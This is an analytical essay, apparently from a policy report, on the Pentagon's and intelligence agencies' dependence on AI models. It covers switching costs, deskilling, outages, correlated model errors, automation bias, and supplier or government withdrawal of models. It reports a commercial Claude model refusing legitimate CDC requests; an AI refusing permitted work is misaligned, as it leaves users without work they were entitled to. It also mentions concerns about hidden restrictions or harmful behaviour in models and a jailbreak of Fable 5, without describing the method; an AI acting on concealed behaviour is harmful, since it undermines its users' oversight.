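Suppose the analysts watching the missile site have a tool that reads translated calls and lists every vehicle mentioned. The team wrote instructions (a prompt) telling the model to separate trucks from cranes, and added a line for each mistake the model kept making. A second program reads the list and puts the vehicles on a map. It requires the date first and the vehicle second. After every change, the team tests the tool on 200 calls with known correct answers.

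A new model may follow the same prompt differently. It may avoid the old model's mistakes but make new ones that the prompt doesn't cover. If it puts the vehicle before the date, the map program may fail, or place the vehicle wrongly without anyone noticing. The 200 calls are still useful, but the team chose many of them because they were difficult for the old model. The team also needs calls that are difficult for the new one, which it finds by using the new model and checking the results by hand.

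This kind of work appears to account for much of the effort of replacing Claude. The trade publication Capacity reported that Pentagon users said the replacement could take up to 18 months, mainly because of the time needed to retrain tools, rebuild connections and recheck dependent systems. Procurement would take less of that time. The estimate now looks too high, at least for classified systems, if Michael was right in September that about 90% of the work there had already moved.

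Albergotti gives one reason a switch might go faster. People at Palantir told him that language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of a customised application. Palantir had an interest in playing down the model's importance during the dispute, and it is unclear what the figure measures. But if most of an application is ordinary software, most of it can stay when the model changes. The team would still have to retest the whole application, because a change in the model's output can cause errors in parts that haven't changed.

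People also get used to a particular model. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Pentagon staff and contractors were reluctant to give up Claude, which they considered better than the alternatives. They may have been right, but people who have spent a year learning how to phrase requests for one model will probably get worse results from another at first, even if the two are equally good.

### The economics of leaving

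In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur analysed a choice between two technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each has a favourite. Suppose each office values its favourite AI model 10 points above the other, and each earlier adopter makes a model worth 2 points more, because there are more shared prompts and more colleagues to ask. An office will give up its favourite once the other model leads by more than five adopters (10 ÷ 2). From then on, every new office chooses the leader, even if its favourite is the other model. A few early choices can settle the outcome, and the winner need not be the technology that would have served everyone best.

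Claude's early lead resembles this, and accreditation gives the first system to arrive an extra advantage. But the model fits the Pentagon less well because Arthur's adopters each decide for themselves, while a defence secretary can order everyone to change at once. Such an order can break the pattern, though the offices still have to pay for the move.

Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian examined those payments in *Information Rules* (1999). They define the total cost of switching as what the customer pays to leave plus what the new supplier pays to win the customer over. If leaving costs an agency $4 million and the rival would spend $1 million on engineers to help, the total is $5 million. When the two products are equally good and cost the same to supply, the current supplier can earn up to about $5 million more from the agency before a rival can profitably replace it. Suppliers therefore have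 a reason to give new customers discounts, which is one way to understand Amazon's $1 billion in credits. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, calls the danger to the customer "hold-up", meaning that whoever has made an investment that is only useful with one partner is exposed to that partner's later demands.

The cost of leaving grows with use. Replacing the missile analysts' system took about 30 weeks in the earlier example. About 22 of those were for choosing a supplier and accrediting the new system, however many tasks it supported. Suppose the other eight weeks went on eight workflows (separate tasks such as translating calls or counting vehicles), with one team spending a week on each. Suppose also that the fixed part of the move costs $2 million and each workflow adds $100,000. Then, for *n* workflows:

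cost of leaving = $2 million + $100,000 × *n*

time to replace = 22 weeks + *n* weeks

| Connected workflows | Cost of leaving | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $2.8 million | 30 weeks |
| 20 | $4 million | 42 weeks |
| 40 | $6 million | 62 weeks |

If a better model would be worth $4 million to the agency over the life of the contract, the agency should switch when it has eight workflows. With 20 workflows it would gain nothing by switching, and with 40 it would lose $2 million, even though neither model has changed. An office that adds a workflow compares the time it will save with the cost of setting it up. The agency does not charge the office for the $100,000 and the extra week that the workflow adds to any later switch.

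The table assumes that workflows are independent. In practice, the translation tool may feed the vehicle list, which feeds the map, so the team has to test the connections as well. Eight workflows have up to 28 connections between pairs, and 40 have up to 780. At half a day each, testing the connections takes at most 14 working days for eight workflows and 390 working days, or 78 weeks, for 40. Few systems connect every workflow to every other, but testing time can still grow faster than the number of workflows.

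More engineers would shorten the reconnection work, and AI might too. Klotz finds that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, are making it cheaper for organisations to build their own programs. An agency could use them to rewrite the map program for a new model in an afternoon. They would help much less with accreditation, or with deciding whether the new translations are good enough to act on. Klotz concludes that organisations should mostly keep buying their regulated and mission-critical systems.

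A large budget doesn't remove the dependence either. The Pentagon can easily afford $6 million, but if its analysts can do without the system for only a week, the 62 weeks are a bigger problem than the cost.

### Staff who lose the manual skill

The oldest fallback is to do the work by hand, which requires people who still know how. AI may leave an agency with fewer of them, because some may leave without being replaced, others may get out of practice, and new staff may never learn.

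There is evidence from medicine that experienced people can get out of practice when they use AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had started to use AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the technology was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found growths in about 28% of patients before and 22% after. The study was not a randomised experiment, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

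*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with beginners, in which some Turkish high-school students used a chatbot based on GPT-4 for their maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

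Neither group did intelligence work, and good public studies of skill loss among analysts are hard to find. The doctors' task is closest to that of an imagery analyst, who also looks for small objects in many pictures and may come to rely on the boxes a model draws. The comparison is much weaker for judging whether a site is for missiles or mining, which takes weeks and draws on many kinds of evidence. Analysts may also find it harder than doctors to notice a decline in their skills, because a doctor can learn from a laboratory test whether a growth was dangerous, while an analyst may wait years to learn what was in the sheds, or never find out.

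Some agencies are already moving the relevant tasks to AI. According to Collins, the CIA plans to have AI sort incoming material and identify trends for analysts to review, and the NSA is also exploring AI for sorting. New analysts might learn what an ordinary week of intercepts looks like by doing this work themselves. One Pentagon official told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wants them to learn to use AI, which is "a different skill". This may well improve their work, but staff who never do a task without AI get no practice for when the AI stops.

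In the first section's example, the translation office's linguists could cover the urgent calls for three days, and switching tools took one day. Suppose that after two years some of the linguists have left, and the rest have only corrected machine drafts. They can now cover the urgent calls for only half a day. Switching tools still takes a day, so the office has become dependent without any change to its software or contracts. The office may not find out until the tool stops, unless it sometimes has the linguists work without the tool.

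## Outages and shared errors when one system serves everyone

On Monday 24 January 2000, the main computer network at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, stopped working. Satellites and other systems kept collecting intelligence, but the computers that sorted and analysed it were down. Three days later the agency's director, Michael Hayden, told his staff to keep the failure secret so that adversaries would not learn that American intelligence was "crippled". People inside an agency can see an outage like this, but they may not notice when a shared system keeps running and gives everyone the same wrong answer.

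### The NSA outage of January 2000

Hayden blamed a software "anomaly" in a complex network running close to capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NSA Blackout Reveals Downside Of Secrecy* (Drogin, 2000). NSA officials told SunSpot (2000), the Baltimore Sun's website, that the daily load of information had overwhelmed the system. Both explanations can be true, since a network with little spare capacity is less able to absorb a fault. The Washington Times (2016) reported that Hayden's memoir called the agency "brain dead" and described technicians shutting down every node of the network while new hardware was being flown in.

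Accounts of how long the outage lasted differ by about a day. The NSA said in its press statement that it lasted 72 hours, which would mean it ended on Thursday evening. Drogin reports that the system restarted early on Friday. Hayden (2000), in *Message from the Director re: Major Systems Failure*, told his staff that the agency resumed operating late on Friday, four days after the crash. Hayden's account is probably closest to what analysts experienced, because he was writing to people who knew when their own machines had come back.

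Recovery cost $1.5 million and thousands of hours of staff time. The NSA lost very little data, because its systems held the incoming intercepts in temporary storage until analysts could process them. The press statement of 29 January described the backlog as almost cleared, but two days later Hayden wrote that "a great deal of work remains to be done". Even saving every intercept doesn't make up for the delay in reading them. If an intercept from Tuesday mentions a meeting on Wednesday, an analyst who reads it on Saturday is too late to watch the meeting.

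The NSA's most important fallback was GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ served the NSA's American customers directly, as well as its own, for "some three days", according to the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee in its *Annual Report 1999-2000* (2000). The committee credited the two countries' close cooperation under their intelligence-sharing agreement, but gave no figure for how much of the NSA's usual output GCHQ could cover. GCHQ could help because it did similar work and its own computers were still running. Two allies that use the same model from the same supplier could lose it at the same time.

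The NSA's engineers also benefited from contingency plans they had made for the "Y2K" problem, the fear that older software would fail when the year changed to 2000. Those plans helped them decide which systems to restart first. Y2K itself caused a three-day failure at the new year in a Pentagon ground system that processed spy satellite data, according to *Defense: Spy system is only major Y2K failure* (Murray, 2000). Officials called the effect insignificant because other systems had supplied all the critical data. In both cases collection continued but processing stopped, and agencies now leave some processing to language models.

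### One faulty file from CrowdStrike

The NSA's failure stayed within one headquarters, but on 19 July 2024 a single update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules over the internet without changing the program itself.

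CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between Falcon and a type of rule the company had introduced in February. These rules could check 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so Falcon never had to read it. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a specific value there. When Falcon tried to read the missing item, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

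The company had tested the rule type several times. Its 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so none could expose the problem. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked each new rule before release, but it was also written for 21 inputs and approved the faulty file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed by then. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage* notes that this was under 1% of all Windows devices, yet the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines. A small share of the world's computers can include nearly every computer in one hospital, and a spare machine with the same security software is no use as a backup because the same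 update can crash it.

Many of the crashed machines kept restarting and crashing, so withdrawing the file did not repair them. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later. An agency that expects to recover as quickly as its supplier can correct a mistake could underestimate its recovery time by a factor of more than a hundred.

A classified network has some protection against this kind of failure, because someone has to bring in each update and can test it first. That protection weakens if the agency wants every new version immediately. The Pentagon reportedly put a version of Gemini into use within four days of its release, which left little time for testing. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines before releasing them more widely, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

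### Why two analysts may count as one

CrowdStrike's validator was a poor check because it was built on the same wrong assumption as the rules it was checking. Similarly, an analyst reviewing a colleague's work may miss an error if both use the same model, and no computer crash would reveal it.

Suppose analysts at two agencies are studying the missile site, and both rely on the same model's translation, which mistakenly renders "crane" as "launcher". Both conclude that the site is for missiles. An official who reads the two reports becomes more confident because the agencies agree, even though both conclusions rest on the same mistranslated word.

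How much a second opinion is worth depends on how often the two analysts are wrong about the same cases. Let *p* be the share of cases that each analyst gets wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in *p*² of cases. If they always make the same errors, both are wrong in *p* of cases. The difference between these two figures is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation *r* says how much of that difference to add:

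chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The table shows what this means when each analyst is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a site is for missiles.

| Correlation (*r*) | Chance that both are wrong | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 90 | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 10% |

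The third column matters because disagreement prompts a supervisor to look again. As the correlation rises, the analysts disagree less often and the agency seems to be doing better, but more mistakes get past both of them. At *r* = 1 the second analyst catches none of the first one's mistakes, so their agreement gives a false sense of confirmation.

The errors of two analysts who share a model will usually have a correlation below 1, because the analysts ask different questions, check different sources and know different things about the region. But some of their errors will come from the model, and hiring a third analyst who uses it won't remove those.

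### What happens when everyone uses the best algorithm

Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one shared algorithm "monoculture", after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can rank them by its own judgment or use a more accurate shared algorithm. Each firm can have good reason to choose the algorithm, but together the firms may hire weaker applicants than if they had all relied on their own judgment. This is because their separate judgments contain different information, which is lost when they all use one ranking.

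Intelligence agencies face a similar choice when they decide which sites to watch. If two agencies each take the top ten from the same model's ranking, they will watch the same ten sites, and neither will watch a site that the model has wrongly placed near the bottom.

Later work is more reassuring about the overall effect on hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much total welfare one kind of hiring market can lose when firms act on shared advice or follow their own interests. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets, and leaves other models of monoculture for future work. The result is less reassuring for an intelligence agency. When a firm wrongly rejects an applicant, the gain to whoever gets the job instead offsets part of the loss, but there is no comparable gain when two agencies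 overlook the same missile site.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

An obvious answer is to give the second analyst a different model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models differ. They used three datasets: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, and 20 models rating how well résumés suited jobs in 1,800 pairings.

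The multiple-choice analysis covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict.

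These percentages measure how often two models make the *same* mistake when both are wrong, while *r* measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same cases, so the percentages can't be used in the formula above. The résumé data comes closer to *r*. Kim and colleagues measured how the models' ratings differed from a person's and found that these differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for two typical models from different companies. But suitability for a job is partly a matter of opinion, so some of what the study counts as error may be reasonable disagreement with that person.

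Models from the same company, or built on the same basic design, had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agency that picks the two best models may therefore be picking two that make the same mistakes. It can't always tell from the product names which models share errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. The models in the study are now old, and the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But if more accurate models still share more errors, the problem has grown as models have improved.

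A simulation in the same study suggests that using different models helps, but much less than fully independent rankings would. In it, 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview, compared with only about 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) if the rankings were independent and random. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the models correctly ranked them low.

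The study also found that when a model graded the answers of a less accurate one, it scored them too high, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An agency that checks its translations with a second model should expect the check to miss some of the mistakes that the two models share.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026), a follow-up on hiring, suggests that post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds, may contribute to this similarity by making different models' biases more alike, particularly biases about age. Methods that make each model more consistent could therefore spread the same distortion across all of them. The paper concludes that testing models one at a time is not enough. An intelligence agency would therefore need to check which cases two models both get wrong, as well as how accurate each one is. Using several models can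 still reduce shared errors, but the number of suppliers doesn't show by how much.

### When people accept the machine's answer

A model's errors do less harm if analysts catch them. Because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have checked it, analysts miss more of these errors and are more likely to make the same mistakes as one another.

For example, suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and two analysts each miss 80% of its mistakes. Assume that they check independently and make no mistakes of their own. Each analyst is then wrong in 8% of cases, and both are wrong in 6.4% (10% × 0.8 × 0.8), so the correlation between their errors is about 0.78. If they check more carefully and each misses only 20% of the mistakes, both are wrong in 0.4% of cases, a sixteenth as many as before, and the correlation falls to about 0.18. The real gain would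 be smaller, because a very convincing mistake is likely to fool both of them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, use such advice in a military task. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly or fully obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

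Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants were less likely to change their answers if they had done well during practice, and more likely to when the images were harder.

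Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, and these percentages measure reliance on advice more than automation bias. The better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changes that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Training in AI may therefore help people judge advice rather than only make them more suspicious of it.

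The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with nothing at stake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at the US Military Academy and found the military group less susceptible to automation bias. It describes this as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. The result is encouraging for agencies that train their staff, although recognising an aircraft in seconds is a different task from studying a missile site for weeks.

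*What is Human in Judgment?* also warns that the danger comes from senior officers' decisions about how an organisation uses its systems, as well as from individual operators. In an example from Horowitz and Kahn, two accidents involving the Patriot air defence system killed three people in 2003. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and established practice favoured the automatic settings. Such a default applies to every crew, however careful its operators are. An agency sets a similar default when it gives analysts a finished draft and ten minutes to approve it.

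### The case for a single well-tested system

Using one system also has advantages. Engineers have only one product to examine, and one correction can reach every user. On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike wrote code to check for the miscount and used it to confirm that no other type of rule had the same fault. An agency with four products would need four suppliers to do this, and might have to test and approve four sets of corrections. Security staff with limited time may also find more faults by concentrating on one system than by dividing their attention among several.

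Using several systems introduces other faults, often where two products connect. The CrowdStrike crash came from a mismatch between two parts of one company's software, one built for 20 inputs and the other for 21. An agency that connects several suppliers' models to one platform has more places where such a mismatch can occur.

Whether an agency is better off with several systems depends on the kind of failure it fears. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year, and the faults are independent. With four systems, the chance of at least one fault is about 19%, but the chance of a fault in all four is roughly six in a million. The agency is therefore safer with one system if a single fault is enough to leak secrets, but safer with four if it mainly fears losing the ability to translate and each system can take over the others' work. The chance of all four failing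 is higher than this if they share a cloud or have similar underlying models. Relying on a single system also leaves the agency more exposed if the supplier deliberately withdraws it or somebody has hidden harmful behaviour in it.

A shared model may also be so accurate that the loss of independence doesn't matter. In the earlier table, two independent analysts who were each wrong 10% of the time were both wrong in 1% of cases. If a shared model raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, it has to cut each analyst's error rate to about 2% to match that 1%. They would then also disagree in only about 20 cases per 1,000 instead of 180, and so need much less checking. Many tasks have only one analyst, and any reduction in errors helps there. A model that cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% would therefore help an analyst working alone, but two analysts with a correlation of 0.5 would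 both be wrong in about 2.6% of cases, more than twice as often as the independent analysts.

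## How suppliers and governments can restrict or withdraw a system

An agency can also lose a working system if its supplier or a government withdraws it. How fast this happens depends mainly on where the model runs. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can cut analysts off in minutes. The supplier can't reach a copy that runs inside a classified network, so its influence there comes from its contract, the way it trained the model and its control of future versions.

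### The levers

A supplier's usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with its model. Anthropic gave the Pentagon's platform partners a looser policy than its ordinary customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 that policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. A supplier can enforce such a policy only if it finds out that a customer has broken it and is willing to act.

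A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, and the model then declines them wherever it runs, without the developer having to enforce the restriction. The model may also decline legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. An analyst studying the missile site could have the same trouble if she asked a commercial model to identify part of a warhead. Anthropic makes a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security customers.

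Suppliers also decide when to release a new version and when to retire an old one. Customers of an online service have to switch to another version before the retirement date and retest their prompts and connected programs. A supplier can end a contract or decline to renew it, and the agency then loses the help of the supplier's engineers as well as the model.

A government can put pressure on the supplier instead of the agency. It can forbid the supplier to serve certain customers, as the United States did in June 2026, or block a plan informally. The White House rejected Anthropic's proposal to offer its Mythos model to about 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. A government can also try to force a company to supply it. In February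 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might obtain Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence.

### What still works on a classified network

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over being designated a supply chain risk. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, described in a declaration how the Pentagon runs Claude Gov. The table combines his account with its implications for contracts and government orders.

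| Lever | Effect once the model is on the classified network |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | Binds the customer by contract only. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or block a use. |
| Automatic monitoring | Gives Anthropic no control. Software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't intervene. |
| Trained refusals | Still work, because they are part of the model. |
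| Remote changes or shutdown | Impossible for Anthropic. The installed model doesn't change. |
| New versions | Anthropic can offer or withhold them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. |
| Ending the contract | Stops support and new versions, and may end the right to use the model. The installed copy runs until someone removes it. |
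| Government order to the supplier | Can stop new deliveries. It does not switch off the installed copy. |

Ramasamy works for one of the parties, but the Pentagon, which tests these models and controls when they go into use, was well placed to contradict him and largely gave up trying. On 17 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. The government told the court the same day that the company could disable or alter its technology in wartime (Frenkel, 2026). Michael's second declaration, a week later, did not repeat his claim and discussed only the risk from updates. At a hearing that month, a government lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic loses all access once Claude is deployed, according to S&P Global. The company repeated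 the point to an appeals court in April, Newsday reported.

The argument then moved to future versions, according to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a July hearing. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, said the army can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the order, but nobody can inspect a large AI model that way. He argued that the Pentagon needs the latest models, and that each new one gives the supplier another chance to add a restriction without saying so. He cited the CDC's refused prompts as an example of what this might look like. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that all of this is true of every advanced AI developer, and that a saboteur would promise the Pentagon anything it wanted instead of arguing with it in public.

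Mongan's reply answers the charge that Anthropic is unusually dangerous, but it doesn't remove the general problem, because it implies the Pentagon is equally exposed to all its suppliers. The court noted that the Pentagon tests each model with the kinds of request it plans to make. These tests should catch refusals that affect ordinary work, like the one the CDC's users found. They are less likely to catch a refusal that appears only in a rare situation nobody thought to test.

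A supplier can put pressure on an agency by no longer offering updates, even without hiding restrictions in them. The installed model would work as well as before, but rival models would improve, and the agency would have to choose between keeping an ageing system and making a costly move to another.

The company that runs the cloud has more direct control than the company that made the model. At the secret level, the cloud supplier runs the service, so its cleared staff operate the machines. Ramasamy's declaration shows that Anthropic has no off switch, but not whether anyone else outside the Pentagon has one.

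### Google leaves Project Maven

In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work for Project Maven, and some resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The following week Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

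Google declined to renew its contract but switched nothing off, so the Pentagon had about nine months to find other contractors. Maven was little more than a year old, and few missions could have relied on it for long. A supplier that gave the same notice today would be leaving a platform with tens of thousands of users.

Google's decision also didn't last. The company dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and its Gemini model was the first on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform that December. An agency that chooses a supplier for its current policy has to allow for the possibility that the company's staff or leaders will tighten or loosen that policy.

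### Microsoft disables services to an Israeli unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls, much of it in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

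Smith said that Microsoft had examined its own business records but not the customer's data, which its privacy commitments protect. The records supported parts of the press reports, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had technical control over the service, but its review in May had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms, and it learned of the suspected breach from journalists. On a classified network, a supplier has no technical control and cannot see the prompts, so enforcing a usage policy depends even more on leaks or on customers reporting their own violations.

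The withdrawal was narrow, since Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The unit also had about seven weeks between the first articles and the announcement, and the Guardian reported that it had moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. If so, the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft. A storage archive is fairly easy to move, but a unit that had built its daily work around Microsoft's AI services would have found it much harder to replace them in seven weeks.

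### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but added software that intercepted dangerous requests and sent them to a weaker model. Three days later, at 5.21 pm Washington time, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter ordering the suspension.

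Anthropic could not check the nationality of every user, so it switched both models off for everyone. TechSpot reports that the company had 90 minutes to act. Its other models stayed available.

The stated reason for the order was a "jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that day that researchers had found one for Fable 5. Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that rival models had similar weaknesses. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed the research and agreed that it didn't justify such a strong reaction. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, replied that a jailbreak that makes a cyber weapon usable is serious by definition. They disagreed partly because Stamos judged the jailbreak by what it added to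 attackers' existing abilities, while Sacks judged it by what the model could do once someone got past its safeguards.

The government's export order was aimed at foreigners, but it reportedly also caused parts of the NSA to lose Mythos 5. There is no sign that Anthropic was enforcing its usage policy against the agency. DiMolfetta cites two anonymous sources, one of whom said that some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose access. Based on other events in the article, that Friday was probably 19 June, a week after the public shutdown. If so, someone made a separate decision about the NSA. Neither source says who cut off the agency's access.

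The second source said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost access because their authority came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos. In April, one of the sources for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had said the NSA was one of the programme's unnamed members. These accounts would be consistent if the red teams used a service that Anthropic ran, while other parts of the agency had their own older version. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that the administration had later lifted the ban on foreign access. This removed the original obstacle to restoring the service.

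A more dramatic explanation for the order also circulated. The day before it, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Rudd has not publicly confirmed this. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said that Warner had misunderstood and that Rudd was describing an authorised test of internal networks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* includes a more limited account that another official gave the Associated Press. In that account, Mythos found some flaws within hours, but this didn't mean that it could exploit them in that time. The public evidence supports only the claim that Mythos found flaws.

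### Whether a supplier may limit lawful uses

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

The Pentagon objects that a company with no public mandate would be entering the chain of command. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, Congress and the courts set the limits on what the armed forces may do, and a supplier that adds its own is making policy that nobody elected it to make. The objection is also practical, because if each of eight suppliers had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer would need to know which model was behind a tool before using it.

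Anthropic says it restricts broad kinds of use and does not interfere in individual operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He said Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, which the company bans, given the harm a mistake could do. He defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, officials may be able to lawfully buy or collect many harmless-looking records, which a model could combine into a detailed picture of someone's life.

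The Pentagon has two pieces of evidence that Anthropic wanted more than this. Michael said in his declarations that the company's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. At the July hearing, Harlow argued that no company executive should ask how the military uses a product, because the answer might affect how the company builds the next version.

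The first piece of evidence is the stronger one. Anthropic offered the exception as a concession, since it would have allowed some uses that a flat ban forbids. But a ban is settled before an operation starts, whereas a telephone call lets a company executive approve or refuse something while the operation is under way. The Pentagon could reasonably refuse that arrangement even if it accepted the ban. The second piece of evidence is weak because the public record doesn't show what the executive asked, the Pentagon identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

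The district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August 2026, but it did not decide that the company's limits were right or that the Pentagon had to accept them. It treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier as undisputed. It also held that publicly insisting on contract terms does not make a company a saboteur. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise calls the government's response retaliation. Both views leave each side free to end the relationship, which works when the customer can replace the product. An agency that depends on the model can't replace it in time, so its right to refuse a supplier's terms is worth much less.

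The reliability argument and the surveillance argument should also be judged separately. Anthropic knows things about Claude's failures that its customers don't, and it can state limits on that basis without claiming authority over their work, as a crane manufacturer does when it states a maximum load. That argument should weaken as models improve or as the Pentagon produces good tests of its own. The surveillance ban rests on a judgment about what the law ought to forbid, and a developer has no special expertise in that. Supporters of the ban can reply that a company may decline to sell something it believes will do harm, and that the word "lawful" offers limited protection when the work is secret and the government's own lawyers usually decide what the word covers.

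### Licences that a supplier can't revoke

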